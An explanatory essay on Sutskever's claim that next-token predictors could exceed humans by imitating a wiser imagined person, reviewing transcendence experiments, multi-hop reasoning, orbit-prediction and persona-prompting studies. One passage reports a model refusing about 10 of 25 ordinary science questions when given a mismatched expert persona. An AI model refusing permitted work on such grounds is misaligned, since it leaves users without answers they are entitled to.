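# Sutskever's claim that next-token predictors can exceed humans by imitating a wiser person

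## What Sutskever said and the objection he was answering

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could surpass people. He was answering a common view that because these models learn mainly by predicting human writing, they can come to think and write about as well as people do, but no better. Sutskever argued that a good enough predictor could work out how an imaginary person, wiser and more capable than anyone real, would act, and could then act that way.

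### How language models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign high probability to the next token of a text, given everything before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

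Here x₁ is the first token, x_T is the last, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimise the loss, which is the sum of −log P over the tokens that actually came next in the training texts. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 100 per cent, and about 4.6 if the model assigned it 1 per cent.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It continues any text it is given, even if the text is a question. Lambert gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

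Software samples text from a model by drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The sampling temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature near zero, the software picks the most probable token every time.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's whole outputs and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train the base model on question-and-answer examples, still by next-token prediction. They then collect people's judgements about which answers are better and train a reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards,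 scores outputs by checking the result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

### The imitation objection

The case against superhuman imitators starts from the loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people write each continuation. Suppose seven in ten writers get a certain puzzle wrong in the same way. The best predictor puts 70 per cent on that wrong answer, and a model that always gave the right one would have a higher loss, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts what people write. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write that one might therefore assume the model can at best match an expert at whatever the expert was trying to do, and they then look for exceptions.

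Missing knowledge is a bigger problem than copied mistakes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) point out that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people have so far understood. They imagine training a model on the thought of earlier ages. It might explain a physical problem by spirits if trained on texts from 5,000 years ago, by God if trained on texts from 1,000 years ago, and by Newton's mechanics if trained on texts from 300 years ago. People got from each stage to the next by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and training on a fixed stock of text includes no such step. On this view, RLHF does not help much. If raters judge an answer without seeing its consequences, they cannot reward a strategy whose merit they don't recognise, so their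 judgement limits how good the model can become.

Silver and Sutton conclude only that imitation in isolation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence "across many important topics and tasks", and they wrote two years after Sutskever spoke. Their version of the objection is still the harder one to answer, because a model that somehow filtered out human slips would avoid the problem in the puzzle example but would be no closer to discovering a new theorem.

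### The exchange with Patel

The interview came out on 27 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Just before the passage, Patel asked whether generative models, the kind that produce text or images, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. Sutskever expected them to go "really, really far". He also thought it quite likely that this exact paradigm was "not quite going to be the AGI form factor", and that the next one would probably integrate various ideas from the past. He declined to say which ideas. The claim he went on to make, that predicting human text has no fixed ceiling at the human level, is therefore fairly narrow. It leaves open what else AGI might need.

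Patel then said you could argue that next-token prediction can only help match human performance and maybe not surpass it, and asked what it would take to surpass it. Sutskever challenged the claim, though he granted that, on the surface, a system that learns to predict what people do can only copy them. He offered a counterargument for why this "might not be quite so". If the base network is smart enough, he said, you just ask it what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Such a person may not exist, but Sutskever saw "a pretty good chance" that the network could extrapolate how one would behave.

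Patel partly agreed and began to ask where the network would get that sort of insight. Sutskever interrupted to answer, "From the data of regular people."

Sutskever argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to that token. He granted that this is statistics, but said that to compress the statistics, a network has to understand what in the world creates them. Human text comes from people with thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things, and he said a good enough predictor could deduce all of these. It should then be able to guess, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", what a person with a given set of characteristics would do, even though no such person exists. His final example was a hypothetical person "with far greater mental ability than the rest of us".

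Patel did not press him and next asked how soon AI systems would supply most of the data for reinforcement learning. Sutskever replied that they already did, since people only trained the reward function. The argument therefore consists of two spoken answers, with no experiment behind them and no claim that any model of 2023 could do what he described. Its hedges make it hard to refute. Sutskever did not say how smart is "smart enough", and "a pretty decent degree" could mean slightly better than the best people or much better. A modest success would confirm his claim, while the failure of any particular model would show only that the model was not yet smart enough.

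### Two other interviews from the same month

Twelve days earlier, Eye on A.I. (2023), the podcast of former *New York Times* correspondent Craig Smith, had released a conversation in which Sutskever explained some of this reasoning. Smith complained that language models don't understand the reality behind the words; ChatGPT had credited him with awards he never won. In the edited transcript on HackerNoon, Sutskever replies that to predict data you need to understand the process that produced it. He says text is only a projection of the world, but a network can recover a lot from it. For example, a network that has only ever processed text represents purple as more similar to blue than to red. In the full recording, transcribed in Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's Insights on AI Evolution*, he also summarizes the idea as "prediction is compression".

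He attributed the invented awards to a different weakness. He said a language model is great at learning about the world but "a little bit less great for producing good outputs". RLHF works on the outputs by training the network not to repeat those that are inappropriate or make no sense. Pre-trained models, he claimed, already have all the knowledge they need about the underlying reality.

Neither transcript of the Smith interview mentions the wiser person, so the interview is not a source for that idea. But the gap between what a network has learned and what it outputs is a problem for the argument. A base model might represent how a wiser person would think and still fail to express it when prompted. If RLHF is needed to bring it out, the raters must recognise wisdom greater than their own, and the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe applies again.

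Sutskever made a similar remark that month to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network that predicts the next word accurately learns a compressed representation of people, including their "hopes, dreams and motivations". To show why better prediction should mean better understanding, he asked Huang to imagine a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit, and to predict the next word.

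### The argument in four premises

Sutskever never laid the argument out formally. It seems to need four premises.

1. Predicting text well requires modelling the people behind it.
2. That model separates people's traits, so it can represent combinations that no real person has.
3. A prompt describing such a person makes the model produce what that person would do.
4. The result exceeds real people to a decent degree.

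Nearly all of Sutskever's argument supports premise 1. He mostly took the other three premises for granted, and they rely heavily on words like "wisdom", which describe things people can recognize but not easily define.

Premise 2 contains two claims. The first is that a network can combine traits that appear separately in its data. For example, it might learn from the papers of a careful statistician and a bold biologist and then write as someone who is both. The second is that it can imitate a person with far greater mental ability than the rest of us, which requires more of a trait than anybody in the data has. This is extrapolation in the strict sense, prediction outside the range of the examples. Sutskever moved from the first claim to the second within a few sentences, but success at the first would be weak evidence for the second. Both depend on how well networks generalise, and in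 November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Premise 3 is implicit in the phrase "you just ask it". By the account Sutskever gave Huang, a base model estimates how a random piece of internet text with a given opening would continue. Ordinary humans have written every text so far that introduces a person of superhuman wisdom. The most likely continuation may therefore be what a novelist would have such a person say, and a better predictor would only match the novelist's writing more closely.

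Premise 4 is partly a claim about the world. Someone who reasons better than anyone alive will outperform everyone alive only on problems where reasoning is what limits people. That may well be true of a maths problem, but it may not be true of a question that depends on an experiment nobody has run.

Sutskever's argument needs all four premises. But if one is false, that doesn't prove the imitation objection, because an imitator might still exceed its sources in a way that doesn't involve an imaginary person.

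### How people have used the passage

The two answers have been remembered longer than the rest of the conversation. In an early listing of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, the subtitle lists topics including building AGI, spies, Taiwan and enlightenment, but doesn't mention prediction. The podcast later retitled the episode "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence". The new title keeps the "could" but changes "performance", the word both men used, to "intelligence", which is a bigger claim.

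In one online discussion, a commenter argued that AI would meet a "soft cap" near human ability because copying a skill is much easier than discovering it. Plenty of 12-year-olds can learn calculus, for example, but inventing it was much harder. Another reader pasted in both of Sutskever's answers and called them "a convincing refutation". The reply was that human language is a very dense record of what people have learned about the world, which is why AI companies work so hard to get it, but that it falls well short of capturing all of reality. On this view, an AI has to sample reality itself to go further, which is far slower. Sutskever's answers do not address this limit, because they are about what a network could deduce about people rather than facts that no one has yet recorded.

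William Benzon found the argument unclear in *How far can next-token prediction take us?*, a November 2024 post on his blog New Savanna. He took Sutskever to be adding up the texts of ordinary people into one "super" person, and objected that ordinary people contradict each other, so no synthesis can include the beliefs of both a flat-earther and an astronomer. This doesn't fit Sutskever's words very well, since he talked about people's characteristics and not about pooling their opinions, and Benzon set the point aside. His main complaint was that Sutskever confuses the minds of the people who write with the world they write about. Writers have access to the world, but their words contain only what language and thought have made of it. A network that learns from those words may approximate how humans think, Benzon wrote, but it can do no more. He also gave Sutskever's second answer to Claude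 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which listed several other faults and identified the confusion between minds and the world only after he had explained it.

The colour example suggests that Benzon draws his distinction too sharply. A network learned from text alone that purple looks more like blue than like red, which is a fact about light and human eyes. But people had repeatedly put that fact into their writing without meaning to. Benzon's distinction is stronger for facts that people's writing does not reflect. It leaves premise 1 mostly intact, since he accepts that a network may model how people think. It counts against premise 4, because a network could reason just as a wiser person would and still lack the observations that person would go out and make.

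## How an imitator can outperform each person it learned from

The imitation objection does not specify which people a model cannot outperform. A model might outperform the average writer on a subject but not the best one. It might also outperform the best all-rounder overall, yet do worse on every question than the person who knows most about it.

### Four standards of "superhuman"

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four standards for outperforming humans. Each compares the model's error with a human error, where error is the squared difference between an answer and the correct one. Below, a is the correct answer, m is the model's answer, hᵢ is person i's answer, and E is the average over questions.

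1. Weak: the model does at least as well as people do on average. E[(a − m)²] ≤ the mean over i of E[(a − hᵢ)²]
2. Medium: it does at least as well as the average of everyone's answers. E[(a − m)²] ≤ E[(a − mean of hᵢ)²]
3. Strong: it does at least as well as the best person. E[(a − m)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²]
4. Super-strong: it does at least as well as the best person on each question. E[(a − m)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²]

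Neither the medium nor the strong standard is always harder to meet. If two people guess that a 100-metre tower is 90 and 110 metres tall, their average is exactly right and beats both guesses. If they guess 100 and 140 metres instead, the first person is exactly right and the average is 20 metres too high.

Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards by cancelling out people's random errors and combining their expertise. The fourth is much harder, and Sutskever's imaginary person would presumably have to meet it, at least on problems where people are limited by their ability to reason.

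### Why an exact imitator only scores the average

Zhang and colleagues use the third standard. They define transcendence as the case in which an imitator scores higher than the best of the people or programs that produced its data:

R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

Here f₁ to f_k are the k sources, f̂ is the model, and R is the average score on a set of test questions.

They first prove that an exact imitator can't do this if all the sources answer the same questions equally often. In that case the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer is the average of the sources' probabilities. At a sampling temperature of 1, software draws answers with exactly those probabilities. The expected score is each answer's probability times its score, added up, so averaging the probabilities also averages the scores:

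R(f̂) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The imitation objection is correct in this setting because an average can't be higher than the largest value in it. The proof already assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so more data or better training would not help.

Lowering the temperature can let an imitator outperform its best source. Software usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities, which favours the large ones. Near a temperature of zero, software always chooses the most probable answer. When all sources count equally, that is the answer they give most often, so choosing it amounts to taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if the winner of that vote scores better than the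 best source.

Suppose three people answer a question correctly with probability 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and each gives a different answer when wrong. The imitator gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.17. At temperature 1 it is right 60% of the time, less often than the best person. At a temperature near zero it is always right. But if three weaker people are right with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 and all make the same mistake, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, and the imitator always gives it at a temperature near zero.

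| Chance that each person is right | Wrong answers | Best person | Imitator at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | all different | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | all the same | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | all different | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.0 |

The people in the last two rows are equally unreliable, but the imitator is always wrong in one row and always right in the other because their mistakes are spread differently. The puzzle that most writers get wrong in the same way belongs in the middle row, so a temperature near zero would make the model get it wrong every time.

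Zhang and colleagues also prove the result without a crowd, for a single source who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. The random picks are spread across the possible answers, so the best answer remains the most common.

The proofs treat each answer as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time, so sampling at low temperature only approximates a vote. Suppose 40 per cent of people say that the capital of Switzerland is Bern, 30 per cent say Zurich and 30 per cent say Zug. Bern wins the vote, but a model that wrote letter by letter and always took the most likely letter would start with Z, because 60 per cent of the answers do.

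### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess in 2024, in the first study to call the effect transcendence. They got the idea from Maia 1, an earlier model that imitated players rated 1100 to 1200 and consistently played at about 1500. A rating of 1500 is roughly average on the scale they used.

The training games came from a set of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess site. Each model had 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and saw only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned by next-token prediction on the written record of moves and results, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

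The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The gains came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by over 5 in some positions. This fits the voting account, because a weak player makes reasonable moves until a sudden blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

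Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data was less varied. They argue that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. In common positions, they found that players' moves varied less in the data with higher rating caps. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three data sets and a measure that leaves out most of the middle game. The experiment also doesn't rule out the possibility that a small model playing without sight of a board reaches its limit at around 1500, whatever games it is trained on.

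The two successful models therefore went from weak to average. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising, their term for cancelling out errors in this way, is not evidence that a model can produce new solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Mistakes that people share

Members of real groups often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The vote therefore fell short of Cunningham's strong standard by 6 points and the super-strong one by 14. The models may have picked up the same errors from the same texts, so a group of people might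 do better.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained language models on texts containing 5,000 maths problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly. An exact imitator would give each version half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability, compared with all possible errors combined. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it gave the correct solution 49 per cent. Models that always picked the most likely token solved 53 per cent of test problems after training with random errors, and 36 per cent after training with consistent ones.

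So a real network can do slightly better than exact imitation, even without a lower temperature, but only when the errors have no pattern it can learn. The advantage is also fragile. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on the same texts. Models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on a larger set of problems, gave the correct solution about 55 to 57 per cent with random errors and about 50 per cent with consistent ones. A popular misconception is much more like a consistent error than a random one, and next-token prediction does little to stop a model from repeating it.

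### Learning from specialists

Voting treats all sources alike, but people mostly write about what they know, so a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. Cunningham calls this advantage specialization. The model also imitates people who write about a topic and are wrong, so it answers questions about astrology like an astrologer.

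The proof about averages does not apply here, because the sources no longer answer the same questions equally often. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent of the time in the other's. Each scores 60 per cent on a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields. If specialists write 90 per cent of the text in their own field, an exact imitator sampled at temperature 1 scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent. If they write only 10 per cent of it, the imitator scores 36 per cent, worse than either person. Cunningham gives conspiracy theories and partisan politics as subjects where the people who talk most may be the least accurate.

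Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this mode skill selection, alongside skill denoising and a third mode, skill generalization. For two sources a and b, they show that selection requires

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well a source scores on a question and g is the probability that the source is the one answering it. Whoever is better on a question must also, on the whole, be the one who writes about it.

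To test the three modes, they built a world of fictional facts that no model could have seen before. They simulated sources who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others, then trained models on what the sources wrote. In the denoising test, 100 sources each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. The model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always took the most likely token, but only about 20 per cent at temperature 1. On a typical fact, some 20 sources agree on the truth while the other 80 are spread over many wrong answers, so the true answer is the most common one even though most sources are wrong.

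In the selection test, each source knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts but tended to write about its own area. With enough sources, the model was almost always right. Such a model can correctly answer far more questions than anyone it learned from, which is surely a large part of why chatbots seem so knowledgeable. But for every question in the test, at least one source already knew the answer.

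### Questions that no single source could answer

Skill generalization is the mode that could meet Cunningham's fourth standard. He calls the idea interpolation and illustrates it with algebra that applies equally well to house prices. Suppose one person knows that a house with a garden and a garage costs £500,000, and that the same house without the garden costs £460,000. Another person knows the first price, and that the house without the garage costs £470,000. Neither can work out the price of the house with no garden and no garage. A model that learned from both people could subtract £40,000 for the garden and £30,000 for the garage from the full price to get £430,000. This would be right if the two effects are additive, so the method depends on the model assuming the right structure.

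In 2023 Cunningham had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no human could. The closest cases were tasks like writing a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode. He also suggested that a model might find a pattern that its human sources had missed, such as a cycle in the movements of Venus, but he had no real example of that either.

Abreu and colleagues tested generalization with two-hop questions, which require using one fact to find another. Such a question might ask for the capital of the country where a fictional person was born, when one source knows the birthplace and another knows the capital. They trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-hop facts that individual sources knew. They then asked it two-hop questions that no single source could answer.

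The model got 34 per cent right. Guessing from simple patterns, such as the most common answer of the right type, would have got 20 per cent. Since the model answered almost every single-fact question correctly, it knew nearly all the facts it needed but usually failed to combine them. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out its reasoning raised it to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the model has written down the country, it needs only the capital, which some source knew. Writing out the reasoning therefore lets the model select facts its sources knew instead of having to generalize beyond them.

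Other experiments have found the same weakness when the model must answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o could not combine two newly learned fictional facts, although they could sometimes combine a fictional fact with a real one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that a network often retrieves the linking fact correctly but then does not use it in its later layers.

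In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on two-hop questions whose linking item had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard network trained to predict every token answered almost none of them. They then designed three networks that explicitly pass the linking item from one stage to the next. Two of these answered nearly all the questions, but only when trained to predict the answer alone. When the same type of network had to predict every token, its accuracy rose during training and then fell. Next-token prediction may therefore be a poor way to teach networks to combine facts, at least in small networks and artificial worlds.

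Large commercial models now do much better. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions right. One example asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. By September, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* had estimated, from an informal test with 24 prompts, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage at most roughly four or five hops. These results show that models can combine facts without writing out the steps, but not that they learned to do so by imitation, because such models are also trained with reinforcement learning. The questions also relied on public facts that a well-read person might know, so the results are little evidence of whether a model can outperform everyone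 it learned from.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a model to copy Stockfish's chess moves after removing every position with certain extra pieces, such as three white queens. In real game positions with such extra pieces, the model still made legal moves 97 per cent of the time, but it chose one of Stockfish's five best moves only 37 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent in ordinary positions. Knowledge of the rules carried over more reliably than skill, although the model did almost as well as usual on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces.

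Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably means gaining an ability that none of the sources had even in part. The new theorems in Silver and Sutton's version of the imitation objection seem to belong in this category.

### What this means for Sutskever's premises

Imitators can outscore every one of their sources, so the simplest form of the imitation objection is wrong. None of the models here had to imagine a wiser person to do this. The results also support a limited form of Sutskever's premise 2, that a network can represent combinations no real person has. A model can hold what many specialists know and sometimes combine it. But these are combinations of knowledge, and Sutskever was talking about traits such as insight and wisdom. If any model had more of an ability than its sources, it was only in the sense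 that it made fewer slips.

The transcendence experiments don't test the other premises. A network can average out blunders without modelling the people who made them, so the results don't support premise 1. Testing premise 3 would require describing an exceptional person in a prompt and checking whether the model played or answered better, which nobody did in these experiments. Premise 4 is about how far such a person's answers would exceed those of real people, and a chess model that rises from 1000 to 1500 by voting is not evidence for it.

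## Whether asking for a wiser person goes beyond what people know

Averaging and combining can let an imitator outscore the people it learned from, but neither involves the imaginary wiser person in Sutskever's argument. That argument requires a network to learn how the people who wrote its training text think, represent someone more capable than any of them, and write as that person when prompted.

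### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Twelve days after Sutskever's interview with Patel came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, published a longer defence of premise 1, the idea that good prediction requires modelling people, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023). He argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves: 8633, 89, 97. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that has read 8633 must factorise it to predict what comes next, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes are large enough.

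Much ordinary text has the same structure. Scientists write up their results after running the experiment, and reporters write the news after it has happened, but a model has to predict the results and the news before reading them. Human mistakes can be hard to predict too. An actress who correctly guesses which errors a character would make may be less error-prone than the character.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later gave another example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, without finding the law behind its motion. In their example, an AI trained only on texts from before 1602 has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes reverses direction across the sky, and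 training would reinforce any part of the network that helped predict when. Brahe's ignorance of the law would not limit the AI, because he recorded where Mars actually appeared. The example also weakens Silver and Sutton's objection a little, since old records can contain the evidence for a discovery that nobody has made yet.

All of this shows that the training task has no ceiling at the human level, but not what a real network will learn from it. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made that point in a reply under Yudkowsky's essay the next day. Kulveit agreed that perfect prediction is unlimited in difficulty, but argued that being human is too, since brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input. On this view, what a system learns depends on how it can reduce its errors most efficiently with limited computing power. The simplest way to predict somebody's systematic mistakes is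 often to copy the process that causes them, while predicting their random mistakes would be like predicting lottery numbers.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, added the analogy of a rock paper scissors game in which you can see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has made no progress towards that.

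Kulveit's reply does not refute premise 1 and may even support it, since copying how people think is one way of modelling them. But a network that predicts people by thinking as they do would tend to have roughly the same limits. Brahe's journal would also be a tiny share of any collection of text, so training would do little to produce a theory of Mars.

The comparison with brains can also support the opposite view. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a brain trained to predict the next sensation ends up knowing that tigers pounce and bite. So a simple training task can produce real knowledge, but we have to find out by experiment how much it produces in a given network.

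### What networks learned from planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment close to the Brahe example. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. The data came to 20 billion tokens. On solar systems it had never seen, the network's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

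They then tested whether the network had found Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had already worked this out should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When they repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

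In a note to *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge such studies. They reply that current models may fall short, but that nothing in principle stops an AI that predicts humans from surpassing them.

Part of the failure came from the network's design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. They fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not pile up. The new network learned that orbits are ellipses. Its internal activity encoded the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). The encoding of the force became nearly perfect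 only when they limited the network to the last two positions, and the R² for the ellipse's shape then fell to about 0.9.

Brahe did not know that planets move in ellipses; Kepler discovered this in Brahe's data after Brahe's death. So in a clean simulation, with the sun fixed at the centre, a predictor can learn a regularity that the person keeping the records might have missed. But the network that learned ellipses made better long-range forecasts than the one that learned forces, so training for accurate prediction favoured ellipses, the shallower theory.

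When Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that had the right legal moves. A language model might likewise represent a writer in just enough detail to predict the next word. Sutskever's claim that good prediction means understanding the underlying reality is true up to a point, but the orbit experiments suggest that a model can predict well while its understanding stops well short of the deepest explanation.

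### A network with a skill setting

According to Premise 2, a network can represent traits in combinations, or to degrees, that no real person has. Chess is a good test case because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games, without giving it the players' ratings. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same method on an untrained network. The network had evidently learned to estimate skill because skill helps to predict moves.

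Karvonen then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference as a skill setting. Adding this setting to the network's activity should make the network play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The table gives the network's percentage score against Stockfish's weakest level, counting a draw as half a win.

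| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The large gain was in games that began with random moves. The classifier attributed 99.4 per cent of these games to weak players, so the network was probably predicting weak moves. Raising the skill setting recovered ability that the network already had, and there was much less to recover in normal games.

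The network never surpassed the skill in its data. Karvonen puts this Stockfish level at about 1300, and by the usual rating formula a score of 72.3 per cent against it corresponds to about 1470. The games in the training data averaged 1690. Pushing the setting too far produced illegal moves and random characters. The experiment is good evidence that a network can represent ability as something separate and adjustable, which is half of premise 2. To test the other half, someone would need to train a network only on weak players' games, raise the setting and see whether the network outplays all of them. Even then, the gain might come from removing blunders, as it did in the transcendence experiments.

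### What a prompt about a sage asks for

Cunningham uses two prompts about Venus to question premise 3, under which describing a wiser person would bring out something that a network contains but no person knows. One prompt is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June, and the other begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If the network has learned a cycle that astronomers have missed, it would still tend to answer the question as an astronomer would, but it would tend to complete the observation record with the true position.

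Sutskever's prompt resembles the question because both are about what somebody would say or do. Records of observations would avoid the problem for planets, but nobody keeps a record of the wisest answers to hard moral or political questions.

The main objection to premise 3 is still that ordinary authors write the words of sages. In symbols, the prediction with the lowest loss is

P(words | a sage speaks) = Σ P(author | a sage speaks) × P(words | author, a sage speaks)

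where the sum runs over the authors who might have written the text. Every one of them is a real person. A well-chosen prompt can shift the weights. The opening of a paper in a leading maths journal, for example, points to better mathematicians than the opening of a fable about a wise man does. But this gets you the best authors there are and no further.

I think the best reply starts from the fact that a network doesn't store a list of authors.

 

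A next-token predictor has to generalise from limited examples, and if it represents ability as a variable, as the chess network did, a prompt might set that variable higher than the level of any author in its training data. Suppose a network is trained on game records that begin with the players' ratings, none above 2800, and is then given a record headed 3500. No training example matches, so the loss doesn't determine what the network should do. It might play better than anyone in the data, play like a 2800, or play nonsense. Prompts about sages are a worse case for Sutskever's claim, because fiction and scripture contain many sages, and a network can continue such a prompt in a familiar way without extrapolating.

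### Expert personas

People have tested a modest version of "you just ask it" many times, by telling a model that it is an expert. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tried this on six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each 25 times per prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a given field, and others told it that it was a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

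On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other set, expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert persona. Low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy, although the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by 9.8 points. When assigned an expert persona from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 10 of every 25 attempts, usually on the ground that it lacked the expertise.

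Earlier results were more mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites work in which role prompts improved reasoning and a study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable gain on factual questions.

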